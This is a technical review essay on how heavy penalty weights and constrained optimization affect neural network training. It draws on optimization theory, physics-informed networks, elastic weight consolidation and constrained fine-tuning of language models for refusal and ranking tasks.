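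*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) examined a real network's Hessian and found that entries linking weights of the same neuron were much larger than the others. Randomly rotating the parameter space destroyed this structure and made Adam converge more slowly, so Adam's usual advantage seems to depend on how a network's parameters line up with the curvature. The gradient of an added constraint need not line up with the parameters in the same way.

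Theory gives little assurance at this scale. In *Towards Quantifying the Preconditioning Effect of Adam*, Das, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) study quadratic functions of d variables, using exact gradients and a version of Adam without the average m. If the Hessian is diagonal, their bound on the number of steps grows with the smaller of d and κ, and holds with constant probability over random starting points. The bound is a large improvement over gradient descent for two variables, but no better for a billion variables and a κ of one million. When the Hessian is far from diagonal, they find, both in theory and in an experiment, that Adam can be slower than gradient descent.

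*Improving Adaptive Moment Optimization via Preconditioner Diagonalization* (2025) proposes rotating the gradients towards the coordinate axes before scaling them. For a single known constraint, Hager's preconditioner handles the steep direction more directly.

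## What do these results predict for fine-tuning with a huge loss term?

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on new data. The objective is still the task loss as a function of the network's parameters, and the penalty weight μ is the developer's value of one million. The constraint function g can be any measure of the forbidden behaviour, such as the average probability the network assigns to the customer's password over a set of prompts.

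Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set up a problem of this kind for language models. Their objective keeps the model's answers close to those of a helpful but unsafe reference model. One constraint requires the model to refuse every harmful prompt with at least a set probability. Another keeps the probability of refusal low on every harmless prompt, because the model could otherwise satisfy the first constraint by refusing everything. They compare three methods, which use a fixed weight like the developer's million, a single adjustable multiplier for the average constraint, or a separate multiplier for each training prompt.

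The earlier results lead to five predictions, each with a condition:

- **Residual violation.** If the task loss rewards the forbidden behaviour, some of it remains at every finite weight, unless the penalty is exact for a threshold that the network can meet.
- **Stalled task learning.** If the measure of the behaviour still changes steeply with the parameters at the solution, a heavy quadratic penalty slows progress on the task.
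- **Sensitivity to the step size.** If the model violates the constraint when the penalty first applies, the first gradients grow in proportion to the weight.
- **Over-satisfaction.** If the loss has no threshold and the weight exceeds the multiplier λ*, the model suppresses the behaviour more than the developer asked and performs worse on the task.
- **Little gain from more weight.** A larger weight achieves nothing at the minimum once a hinge penalty is exact, and it has no direct effect on prompts outside the training set.

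### A forbidden output in 1 per cent of the data

The following illustration reduces the network to a single number. Suppose the training data contain one prompt many times, and the forbidden output follows it in 1 per cent of cases. The model gives that output a probability p, so the average task loss is

−0.01 log p − 0.99 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.01. The developer adds μp. At the minimum of the total, the derivative with respect to p is zero:

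−0.01/p + 0.99/(1 − p) + μ = 0.

When p is small, the middle term is close to 1, so

p ≈ 0.01/(1 + μ).

The table compares this weighted sum with a hinge penalty, μ max(0, p − 0.001), which allows a probability of one in a thousand.

| Weight μ | p with the weighted sum | Task loss with the weighted sum | p with the hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 0.066 | 0.0017 |
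| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.071 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.115 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.184 | 0.001 |

With the weighted sum, p never reaches zero. When the weight is already large, each tenfold increase in it divides p by ten and adds about 0.023 to the task loss. If a probability of one in a thousand was acceptable, a weight of 1,000 makes the output 100 times rarer than necessary.

The hinge penalty needs only a weight above the multiplier λ*, which here is 0.01/0.001 − 0.99/0.999, or about 9. Stricter limits need larger weights, about 10,000 for a limit of one in a million and about 10 million for one in a billion. The developer's weight of one million would therefore be too small for the one-in-a-billion limit.

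A quadratic penalty, (μ/2)p², is much weaker. It leaves the probability p at 0.0027 when μ is 1,000 and at 0.0001 when μ is a million. The probability falls only in proportion to 1/√μ. The rule λ*/μ does not apply because the task loss rises without limit as p approaches zero, so the constraint p = 0 has no finite multiplier.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of weight. In a task where a model decides when to use a software tool, Hounie and colleagues limit the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself. In the illustration, a hinge penalty on log p with a weight of 0.01 would enforce any limit below 1 per cent, however strict. But if the developer used log p without a threshold, the total would have no minimum at any weight above 0.01, because it would keep falling as p approached zero.

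### Large gradients at the start

A network does not adjust p directly. It computes a score for each possible output, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With only two outcomes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between their logits. The second derivative of the total loss with respect to z is

p(1 − p)(1 + μ(1 − 2p)).

At the minimum, this is close to 0.01 for every penalty weight μ, about the same as without a penalty. The probability p changes with z at a rate of p(1 − p), which shrinks as p does and cancels the growth of μ. So in this example, a huge penalty weight does not make the solution ill-conditioned.

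The first training step can far overshoot the minimum. Suppose the model has already learned the data, so p = 0.01 and z = −4.6. The slope of the total loss is then 0.0099μ, or 9,900 at a weight of a million. One step of plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves z to about −9,900, although the minimum is at −18.4. At −9,900 the penalty has practically no slope, and the task loss pulls z back by only 0.01 per step, so the return takes nearly a million steps. The task loss is about 99 when the return begins, compared with 0.18 at the minimum. If the developer stops the run earlier, the output will be far rarer than the formula predicts, because z will still be below −18.4.

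A step size of 0.001 avoids the overshoot, but near the minimum each step removes only a hundred-thousandth of the remaining error. Clipping the gradient to a length of 1 works much better here, and brings p within a factor of two of its minimizing value in fewer than 100 steps. In a real network the logits of different outputs depend on shared parameters, so a very large first step could also damage answers unrelated to the password.

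Other requirements do produce an ill-conditioned solution. Suppose a developer uses a quadratic penalty to require a model to refuse a harmful prompt with at least 90 per cent probability, while answering lowers the task loss. Near the 90 per cent limit, the derivative of the refusal probability with respect to its logit is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The penalty therefore adds a curvature of about 0.09²μ, or 8,100 when the weight μ is a million. By this reasoning, learning is more likely to stall when a developer requires a behaviour at an intermediate probability than when they suppress an output almost completely.

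### When the task and the penalty agree

The theory predicts no conflict if one setting of the network's parameters minimizes both the task loss and the penalty. Any setting with a higher task loss or a positive penalty then has a higher total loss, whatever the positive weight on the penalty. The multiplier is zero, and a weight of a million gives the same minimizers as a weight of 1. The larger weight can still slow training, as it did in the two-variable problem with the constraint u = 2.

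Agreement is more likely in an over-parameterized network, which has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Many parameter settings may reach the lowest task loss, and one of them may also meet the constraint. For example, if no question in the task data has the password as its answer, a large network can probably learn the task and suppress the password too.

Adding parameters does not help if the training data contain the conflict. In the illustration, the model can give p any value, yet the task loss is lowest at 0.01. If every training example had a different prompt, a large network could memorize which 1 per cent of them lead to the forbidden output. The task loss on those prompts would then be lowest at a probability of 1, while the penalty would be lowest at 0. Deleting these examples would remove the conflict, so a developer who can find them may not need a heavy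 penalty.

After the deletion, the task loss in the illustration is −log(1 − p). It and the penalty both push z down indefinitely, and the length of the run determines how small p becomes. Starting from p = 0.01, gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches a probability of about

1/(100 + (1 + μ)t)

after t steps, provided μ is not too large. After 10,000 steps, p is about 0.0001 without a penalty and 0.00001 with a weight of 9. A larger weight speeds up the suppression here even though it doesn't change what the two losses favour.

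Early stopping also affects the other predictions, because it may leave the parameters far from any minimizer. Developers often end fine-tuning after a fixed number of passes through the data, or when the loss on held-out examples stops improving. If a heavy penalty makes the problem ill-conditioned, a short run would produce a compliant model that has learned little of the task. Its low rate of violations would not show that the penalty and the task are compatible, because a conflict might appear only with longer training.

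### Sampling and constrained-learning theory

The developer can compute the penalty only on training prompts. The model's behaviour on other prompts changes only because it uses the same parameters, and the penalty has no term to correct violations there. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained training has the same limit.

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, define what a developer can hope for. A learning method succeeds if, given enough examples and with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, its result has these properties:

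- Its expected task loss is within ε of the best feasible value.
- It exceeds the limit on each average constraint by at most ε.
- It meets each pointwise constraint, which should hold for every individual input, except on a set of inputs with a total probability of at most ε.

Here ε is a tolerance for error, not the threshold of the constraint. The number of examples required is a constant times

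(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the class of models can fit. Unconstrained learning needs about the same number.

The tolerance for pointwise constraints shows up in practice. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and required each prediction to stay almost the same if the recorded gender changed. Changing the gender altered about 8 per cent of the test predictions without the constraint and less than 1 per cent with it. This large improvement doesn't establish that the requirement holds for everyone.

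They also say that classical learning theory covers the total loss a developer minimizes but not the requirement inside it. With a huge weight, this is only partly true. If neither the task loss nor the violation g can be negative, g is at most the total loss divided by the weight μ, so a limit on the total also limits the violation. But μ also multiplies the sampling error in g, and dividing by μ returns that error to its original size, so the developer gains no extra assurance that the model will meet the requirement on new prompts.

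Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, extend the theory to losses such as error rates. With high probability, the solution exceeds each limit on new data by no more than a sampling error ζ, which shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N examples. They assume that:

- The losses are bounded and do not change abruptly with the model's output.
- Average losses on the sample are close to the expected losses for all parameter settings at once.
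- The class of models is rich enough to approximate averages of its members.
- Some setting meets every constraint with room to spare.

For non-convex losses, the theorem also requires that no single input have positive probability. Text prompts are discrete, so they do not meet this condition exactly. The theorem guarantees only that at least one minimizer of the Lagrangian has these properties, and training may find a different one.

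The assumption about average losses is useful on its own because it holds for every parameter setting, however the developer found it. If a penalized run reaches an average probability of 0.001 on the training prompts, the expected probability on similar prompts is at most 0.001 + ζ, whether the penalty weight is 10 or a million.

In Chamon and colleagues' bound, N counts only the examples to which the constraint applies. A developer might have a million task examples but only 500 harmful prompts. With N at 500, one term of the bound is about 0.055 at 95 per cent confidence, which is already 55 times a limit of one in a thousand before adding the terms for the network's complexity.

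The formula for the number of examples is also discouraging for large networks. If d is about a billion, which is plausible for a network with a billion parameters, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ examples for a tolerance of 0.001, times the unspecified constant. Fewer examples may be enough, since the bound is sufficient but not necessary, and networks often do better than such bounds suggest. But the theory gives no useful numerical assurance for the developer's model.

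Enforcing a constraint exactly on the sample can also rule out the best model. Chamon and colleagues give an example with two models, where the better one only just meets two constraints. On a sample, the two constraints shift by the same random amount in opposite directions, so with probability 1 one of them excludes the better model. The method then picks the other model, whose expected loss is 1/8 instead of 1/16, however large the sample. This conflicts with Chamon and Ribeiro's earlier theorem that constrained training on a sample achieves near-optimal loss whenever the class is learnable without constraints. Loosening the sampled constraints slightly would keep the better model, but the right amount is hard to estimate.

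Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) argue in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* that all guarantees of this kind depend on the data distribution, for example through how much room the constraints leave. A developer cannot know this from the model and the losses alone. The researchers also prove that, for the very flexible class of functions they study, no single sample size is enough for every distribution.

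They also describe a difficulty with using multipliers to select a model. In a non-convex problem, the best multiplier may determine only an average over several models, none of which has to meet the constraints by itself. This happens in the earlier problem of minimizing cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, where the best multiplier leads only to a mixture of 0 and π/2. Rahimi and colleagues measure the resulting shortfall with a single problem-dependent number, which more data cannot reduce. The augmented Lagrangian guarantee of Boero and colleagues has no such residual error, but it requires stronger assumptions.

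### Rare prompts and large multipliers

A limit on every prompt is harder to learn than a limit on the average. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) points out that enforcing such a constraint only on a sample relaxes it everywhere else. Their example is to minimize (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for every x between 0 and 1. The solution is θ = 0, but training on a sample gives θ equal to the smallest x in the sample.

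If x is spread evenly, 1,000 examples typically give a θ of about 0.001. If values near zero are so rare that the probability of falling below x is about e^(−1/x), 1,000 examples give a θ of about 0.14, and a million still give about 0.07. New cases violate the constraint about as rarely under the second distribution as under the first, but the worst violation is far larger.

In this theory, each input has its own multiplier, which measures how strongly the constraint at that input affects the best objective value, relative to the input's probability. A large multiplier therefore marks an input that matters a lot but that the sample will probably miss.

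In a test of the theory, a network was trained to predict whether a group of cooperating AI agents would solve a programming problem. The problems came from two collections, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval than from the other. The HumanEval examples received larger multipliers, as the theory predicted. With the multipliers capped at 1, accuracy on HumanEval was 10 per cent higher than with ordinary training, and accuracy on the larger collection was 0.7 per cent lower.

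Capping every multiplier at γ has the same effect in the theory as replacing each example's limit with a hinge penalty, which adds γ to the loss per unit of violation. Boero and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the optimal value computed from the multipliers, and this bound contains the term γζ, where ζ is a sampling error. If ζ shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, a tenfold larger γ needs 100 times as many examples to keep this term the same. A larger per-example penalty enforces the limits more strictly on the training prompts but weakens the guarantee about how well the result represents the full problem.

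### What a test without violations establishes

Testing one finished model takes far fewer examples than guaranteeing a result for every model that training might produce. Suppose the developer independently draws n new prompts from the distribution the model will receive in use, samples one answer to each, and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The developer can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the violation rate is below about 3/n.

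If a model gives 10,000 answers without a violation, we can be 95 per cent confident that its violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In the illustration, a penalty weight of 1,000 leaves a probability of 10⁻⁵, so the model would produce the password about ten times in every million answers. A test of 10,000 answers would miss this about 90 per cent of the time. Showing that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 clean answers. With a weight of a million, the rate falls to 10⁻⁸, and confirming that takes about 300 million.

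If the forbidden output is a single fixed string, the developer can do better by computing its probability on each test prompt than by waiting for it to appear. If none of n prompts gives it a probability above the limit, then, with the same confidence, at most about 3/n of all such prompts do. This doesn't work as well for behaviour that can take many forms, such as giving dangerous advice.

The prompts must also be new. Training prompts do not count because the developer fitted the model to them, and reusing a test set to choose between weights weakens the bound. If the developer tests 20 models on the same prompts and keeps one without violations, a simple correction for the 20 chances of a lucky result doubles the bound to about 6/n. No such correction covers users who search for a prompt that produces the password, because their prompts do not come from the distribution the developer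 sampled.

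## What happened when neural networks were trained with heavy penalties?

The most detailed evidence on training with penalties comes from physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations. Researchers often know the exact solution, so they can measure the trained network's error as well as its loss. These studies support the predictions about stalled learning and step sizes. In several of them, though, the penalty weight was only 1, and the penalty was heavy because of the equation it enforced.

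### How a physics-informed network works

An example is the convection equation,

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0,

which describes a pattern u that moves along x at speed β without changing shape. The network takes a position x and a time t and outputs an estimate of u. Software differentiates this output with respect to x and t and puts the derivatives into the left side of the equation. The result is the residual, which is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation. The loss is

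(squared error in the initial and boundary conditions) + μ × (mean squared residual),

with the residual averaged over a large set of training points. The first term is the objective, and the second is a quadratic penalty for the constraint that the residual be zero.

The exact solution makes both terms zero, so a network large enough to represent it can satisfy the task and the penalty together. Such problems can't test the prediction about residual violation, but they are a good test of whether a penalty slows training.

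### Failure as the equation gets harder

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, started from the pattern sin x, for which the exact solution is sin(x − βt), and made the problem harder by increasing β. They trained a network with four layers of 50 units using L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method. They tried a wide range of step sizes and averaged the results over at least ten random starts. The table gives the relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the size of the true solution, so a network that output zero everywhere would have an error of 100 per cent.

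| β | Error with ordinary training | Error with gradually increasing β |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

The last column shows results for a network trained first with a small β and then with β raised in stages, each starting from the previous stage's parameters. Both columns used the same network, so it could represent the solution, and the failure came from training. The procedure resembles gradually increasing the penalty weight with a warm start at each stage, except that raising β makes the constraint itself harder.

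The penalty weight μ had much less effect on the error. At β = 30, Krishnapriyan and colleagues also varied μ and plotted the loss around the trained parameters, along the two directions of highest curvature. The loss surface became more rugged as μ rose, but the error stayed high at every weight and fell slightly at the larger ones.

The residual helps to explain this, because β multiplies its x-derivative but not its t-derivative. Raising β from 1 to 30 therefore multiplies the weight on the squared x-derivative by 900 and leaves the weight on the squared t-derivative unchanged. Changing μ scales both weights equally, so it can't restore the balance. The researchers roughly estimate that the condition number of the penalty term grows in proportion to (βN)² on a grid of size N, and in proportion to N⁴ for an equation with diffusion, which involves second derivatives.

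Another test used a reaction equation, ∂u/∂t = ρu(1 − u), and one trained network predicted a value close to zero everywhere. The constant zero satisfies this equation exactly, and only the initial condition rules it out. The network nearly met the constraint but failed at the objective, which is consistent with the prediction that task learning would stall. At ρ = 10 the error was 99.6 per cent. Training on short stretches of time, with the solution at the end of each stretch used as the initial condition for the next, reduced the error to 6.9 per cent.

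These failures came mainly from the stiffness of the equation, meaning the very unequal curvatures it creates, and from starting training on the hard problem with random parameters. A different penalty weight would not have fixed them.

### A heavy penalty with a weight of 1

Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020), in *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks*, found a case where the balance between the two terms did matter. They trained a network to solve the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves, on a square where the exact solution was sin(πx) sin(4πy). They gave the residual and the boundary error a weight of 1 each. After 40,000 steps of Adam, the relative error was between 15 and 19 per cent, and the network fitted the boundary poorly. The gradients of the boundary term were close to zero in every layer, while those of the residual were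 much larger.

The equation's second derivatives explain the difference. If the network's error has the same shape as the solution, its second derivatives add up to 17π², or about 168, times the error itself. Squaring makes the error count about 28,000 times as much in that part of the residual as it would if measured directly. A weight of 1 therefore acts like a much heavier one, as it would if violations were measured in smaller units. For a simpler equation with solution sin(Cx), Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the residual's gradient that grows as C⁴, while their bound on the boundary term's gradient does not depend on C.

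Some eigenvalues of the residual loss's Hessian reached 100,000, which would force plain gradient descent to use a step size below 0.00002. The eigenvalues for the boundary loss stayed relatively small. Even though Adam used the exact gradient over all training points, the residual loss oscillated wildly, and the oscillations shrank only as the step size decreased. The boundary loss fell over the same period. This supports the prediction that heavy penalties make training sensitive to the step size.

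Their remedy adjusts the weight of the boundary term during training, moving it towards the ratio of the largest entry in the residual's gradient to the average entry in the boundary term's gradient. With the same network and the same number of steps, the relative error fell to 1.3 per cent. A modified network architecture reduced it further, to 0.4 per cent.

Only the ratio of the two weights affects the minimizer, so raising the weight on the boundary term has the same effect as lowering the penalty weight μ. In this experiment, the equation's derivatives made the effective weight too large. Reweighting can correct an imbalance between terms but not unequal curvatures within the residual, which may be why changing μ helped so little with the convection equation.

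### Better optimizers on the same loss

Rathore, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Training PINNs*, kept the loss fixed and changed the optimizer. They trained networks of four widths on convection, reaction and wave equations, at settings that earlier papers had found difficult. Every run weighted the loss terms equally and lasted 41,000 iterations. Near the end of training, the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian were above 1,000 for the reaction equation, 10,000 for convection and 100,000 for the wave equation, while many others were close to zero. The residual was the worst-conditioned part of the loss.

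The table shows the lowest relative errors they obtained.

| Optimizer | Convection | Reaction | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 6.0% | 2.1% | 34.9% |
| L-BFGS | 0.8% | 3.8% | 33.5% |
| Adam, then L-BFGS | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Adam, then L-BFGS, then a Newton method | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

L-BFGS uses past gradients to rescale the steep and shallow directions, which reduced the condition number at least a thousandfold. It often stopped too early, before the gradient reached zero, because no step length it tried met its acceptance rules. The Newton method in the last row uses looser acceptance rules and computes each step with preconditioned conjugate gradients. When Rathore and colleagues used plain gradient descent for this last stage instead, the error did not improve.

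This is the clearest evidence in these studies that ill-conditioning slows the training of networks and that second-order steps help, as they did on the two-variable problem. But the experiment never varied the penalty weight, so it does not show how much worse training would have been with a heavier penalty. The better steps are also slow to compute. On the wave equation, an iteration of the Newton method took about 322 times as long as one of L-BFGS.

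Stopping training when the penalty looked small could still leave an inaccurate solution. On the convection equation, a loss of 0.001 corresponded to a relative error of about 10 per cent, and reducing the error to 1 per cent required a loss of about 0.00001. The loss is a squared quantity, so a tenfold smaller error needs a hundredfold smaller loss.

Adding training points can make the optimization harder too. Rathore and colleagues prove that, for a class of linear equations and a network that can fit the training points exactly, the condition number grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to some power greater than ½. Gradient descent therefore needs more steps when the equation is checked in more places.

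*PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) proposes a different explanation in its title. A network that overfits satisfies the equation at its training points but not elsewhere. Rathore and colleagues found some networks, mostly for the reaction equation, with relative errors near 100 per cent and almost no loss. A better optimizer would not help there, because the loss is already close to its minimum. Overfitting is a less convincing explanation when the loss stays high, as it did for the convection equation at large β.

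### Rising weights and multipliers

The objective and the equation conflict when researchers use a network to design something. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Constraints for Inverse Design*, Lu, Pestourie and colleagues (2021) looked for structures that produce a desired physical effect. One network represents the structure and another represents the physical field around it. The objective measures how good the design is, and the constraint requires the field to obey the equation. The best score on the objective usually requires a field that violates the equation slightly, so a fixed penalty weight generally leads to an invalid solution, as the prediction about residual violation implies.

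They describe three ways to handle the equation: a fixed weight, a penalty whose weight rises by a constant factor after each round of training, and an augmented Lagrangian with a separate multiplier for each equation at each training point. They warn that large weights cause ill-conditioning, and that training that starts with small weights can settle in a poor local minimum.

Lu and colleagues applied their approach to a holography problem in optics and to a problem in slow, viscous flow. The approach achieved the same objective values as conventional numerical methods, often with simpler and smoother designs. When the penalty weight is fixed, the remaining constraint violation comes from the weight itself, so a better optimizer would reach the same invalid minimizer faster.

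They avoided penalties altogether for some boundary conditions. Suppose the solution must equal g(x) at both ends of the interval from a to b. If N(x) is the network's output, the program can use

g(x) + (x − a)(b − x)N(x)

as the solution. The product is zero at both ends, so the condition holds exactly for all parameters, without a weight. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (2026) treats such built-in constraints, rising penalties and augmented Lagrangians as the three standard approaches to compare a new method against.

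Hu, Basir and Senocak (2025), in *Conditionally adaptive augmented Lagrangian method for physics-informed learning*, tested how quickly the weight should rise. They reversed the usual roles, making the residual the objective and the other conditions the constraints. One test problem was heat flow through a bar made of two materials, where the constraints covered the initial temperature, the temperature at the ends and the heat flux. They compared three schedules for the augmented Lagrangian, all starting from a weight of 1:

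- Double the weight after every training step, up to 10,000.
- Double it only when the violation fails to fall, again up to 10,000.
- Give each constraint its own weight, and change the weights and multipliers only when the total loss has nearly stopped falling.

With the constraints averaged over all points, the networks on both doubling schedules failed to converge, while the third schedule gave a solution close to the exact one. Doubling the penalty at every step brings it to its cap after 14 steps, long before the network has learned much, and the conditional version reached the cap by about step 500. Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to early ill-conditioning.

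The weight's final size is probably not the whole explanation. The third schedule sets each weight to at least 1/√v, where v is a running average of the squared constraint value, and its formula would allow weights up to 100 million in this test. A weight gets that large only if its constraint is already almost satisfied, which agrees with the theory that a heavy weight does less harm near the solution. However, the schedules also differ in when they update the multipliers and in whether the constraints share a weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

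It is also weak evidence on whether multipliers are better than penalties. All three schedules use multipliers, and each constraint value is an average of squared errors. Multiplying that average by λ gives an ordinary quadratic penalty with weight 2λ. Because the average is never negative, the update λ + μc never decreases λ. The multiplier therefore acts as another penalty weight that rises during training.

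The results were similar on a second problem, a wave spreading out from a sudden jump, for which Hu and colleagues used Adam and repeated each run five times. Only the third schedule gave accurate solutions at the final time. The schedule that doubled at every step remained inaccurate even on a finer grid. An earlier version of the approach, *An adaptive augmented Lagrangian method* (2023), also gave each constraint its own weight, but lowered the weight when the multiplier's updates were large and changing rapidly. Hu and colleagues point out that such a rule can relax a constraint just as its violation grows, so they never let a weight fall.

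Outside physics, quadratic penalties did better than multipliers in two earlier studies, but according to Kervadec and colleagues, the multiplier methods in both were approximations. The solver for human pose estimation enforced only a random subset of the constraints at each step, so it could violate constraints it had just satisfied. The image segmentation method trained the network to match a separate distribution that met the constraints, rather than constraining the network's output directly. These results are evidence against particular ways of using multipliers in large networks, and weaker evidence against augmented Lagrangians in general.

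### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits this with a quadratic penalty on changes to the parameters. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) gives the loss as

(new task loss) + (μ/2) ∑ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how important that parameter was. The effective weight on each parameter is μFᵢ, so a moderate μ can still produce a very heavy penalty on a few parameters.

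*Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* (2022) reports that importances can become extremely large in several common types of network, and that gradients then explode or accuracy falls. Accuracy falls when the penalty's gradient is several orders of magnitude larger than the new task's, which fits the prediction that learning of the new task would stall.

The gradients explode because the step size exceeds the stability limit. With plain gradient descent, each step multiplies the deviation θᵢ − θᵢ* by about 1 − sμFᵢ, where s is the step size. If s is 0.001 and μFᵢ is a million, this factor is −999. Training starts at the old values, where the penalty and its gradient are both zero. But if the new task has a gradient of 1, the first step creates a deviation of 0.001, the second turns it into a deviation of about 1 in the opposite direction, and the third into one of nearly 1,000.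 Training can therefore become unstable even when the model meets every constraint at the start, a case the earlier prediction about step sizes was too narrow to cover.

The 2022 paper describes a remedy that replaces Fᵢ with

Fᵢ/(sμFᵢ + 1).

The remedy works by applying less than the full weight. In the example, the effective weight falls from a million to 999, and each step removes 99.9 per cent of the deviation without overshooting. However large μ becomes, the effective weight stays below 1/s, so the largest useful weight depends on the step size.

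A large μ does not always cause instability. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) trained networks on pairs of tasks with increasing penalty weights, and forgetting generally decreased as the weight rose. More similar tasks needed a larger weight to have any effect. At a weight of 10,000, the learning curves were almost the same however similar the tasks were. The networks also relied more on units that the old task had left unused. A heavy penalty of this kind can therefore leave room for new learning if some parameters have low importance, much as a constraint still allows the objective to improve in directions tangent to it.

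Adam should handle very unequal importances better than plain gradient descent does, because the penalty acts on each parameter separately.

*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) changes how importances are computed by dividing each old example's contribution by a measure of the squared error in the network's output, so that changing the units of the loss does not change the penalty. A damping term, set to 1 per cent of the median of that measure, prevents enormous importances for examples that the network already fits almost perfectly.

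## What happened when language models were fine-tuned with penalties or constraints?

A language model has to meet a requirement on thousands of different prompts, and some are much harder than others. Hounie and colleagues tested how well a single penalty weight copes with this. They compared four ways to enforce the same requirement:

- **Fixed penalty.** Every example has the same fixed weight and there is no threshold, so this is a weighted sum.
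- **Average constraint.** The constraint function must stay below a threshold on average, and training adjusts a single multiplier.
- **Per-example constraints.** Every training example must meet the threshold and has its own multiplier in an augmented Lagrangian.
- **Relaxed constraints.** Each example may exceed its threshold by an amount r, which adds βr² to the loss.

They used three tasks: ranking search results, deciding when to call a software tool, and refusing harmful requests.

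### One weight for easy and hard examples

In the ranking task, each search query came with one relevant passage and nine irrelevant ones. The objective was to rank short passages first, which saves computation when a language model later reads them. The constraint required the relevant passage to outscore each irrelevant one by a set margin.

The table shows results on test queries. The surplus is the average amount by which the scores exceeded the required margin. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the relevant passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

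| Method | Average surplus | Average violation in the worst 5% | Tokens per passage in the top three | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, weight 0.1 | 74 | 224 | 43.5 | 0.39 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 162 | 112 | 62.2 | 0.59 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 185 | 21 | 71.5 | 0.62 |
| Average constraint, margin 100 | 155 | 145 | 64.2 | 0.64 |
| Per-example constraints, margin 3 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 67.0 | 0.74 |

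The fixed penalty over-satisfied the constraint on most examples, as expected in theory for a weighted sum, but left large violations on the hardest ones. Hounie and colleagues conclude that a larger weight reduces moderate violations but leaves the worst ones largely unchanged. Their figures only partly support this, because the worst violations did not improve between weights of 0.1 and 0.2 but were less than a tenth as large at a weight of 10. At that weight, the passages were almost as long as those from a ranker that ignored length (73.6 tokens), and the ranking was still worse than that ranker's.

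Tightening the average constraint didn't help with the worst cases either. Like a weighted sum, an average constraint applies the same multiplier to every example. Suppose an easy example needs a multiplier of 1 and a hard one needs 100. With a weight of 10, a weighted sum keeps pushing the easy example long after it has met its threshold, while the hard one still violates its own. With a weight of 100, it pushes the easy example 100 times as hard as necessary.

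The tool-calling results were closer. The model had to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and explaining that no suitable tool was available. Hounie and colleagues tried fixed penalty weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and chose 1 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out data. The average violation in the worst 5 per cent was 16 with the fixed penalty, 18 with the average constraint and 9.4 with per-example constraints. With one of the two models, however, a preference-training method that includes a fixed-weight term had a slightly higher average score across the types of decision than per-example constraints did.

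They also varied the weight of the quadratic term in the augmented Lagrangian on the ranking task, from μ = 2 to μ = 2,000 in the notation used here. The mean reciprocal rank stayed near 0.74, but the average length of the top three passages rose from 67.0 to 73.3 tokens, almost the same as for the ranker that ignored length. The heavier quadratic term cancelled nearly all the progress on the objective. This is consistent with stalled task learning, but without longer runs it's impossible to tell whether the model would eventually have caught up.

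### Refusing harmful requests

For the safety task, Hounie and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that followed instructions but refused none of the harmful test prompts. Training had to make the model likely to refuse harmful prompts and unlikely to refuse harmless ones, while keeping its answers to ordinary instructions close to the original ones.

In the worst 5 per cent of test cases, the average constraint violation, in log-probability per token, was 0.32 with the fixed penalty, 0.31 with the average constraint and 0.09 with per-example constraints. For a ten-token refusal, a shortfall of 0.32 per token makes the whole refusal about 25 times less probable than required, and a shortfall of 0.09 makes it about 2.5 times less probable. Per-example constraints also changed the answers to ordinary instructions least, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original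 model of 0.19, compared with 0.38 for the average constraint and 1.9 for the fixed penalty.

Another comparison measured how often the models refused harmful prompts. It also measured their win rate on ordinary instructions, which is how often the language model GPT-5.1 preferred their answers to the original model's. A win rate of 50 per cent means no loss of helpfulness.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Win rate |
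|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 50.0% |
| Average constraint, loosest | 39.7% | 49.6% |
| Average constraint, strictest | 100% | 41.2% |
| Relaxed constraints, β = 5 | 21.0% | 49.9% |
| Relaxed constraints, β = 10 | 49.3% | 48.4% |
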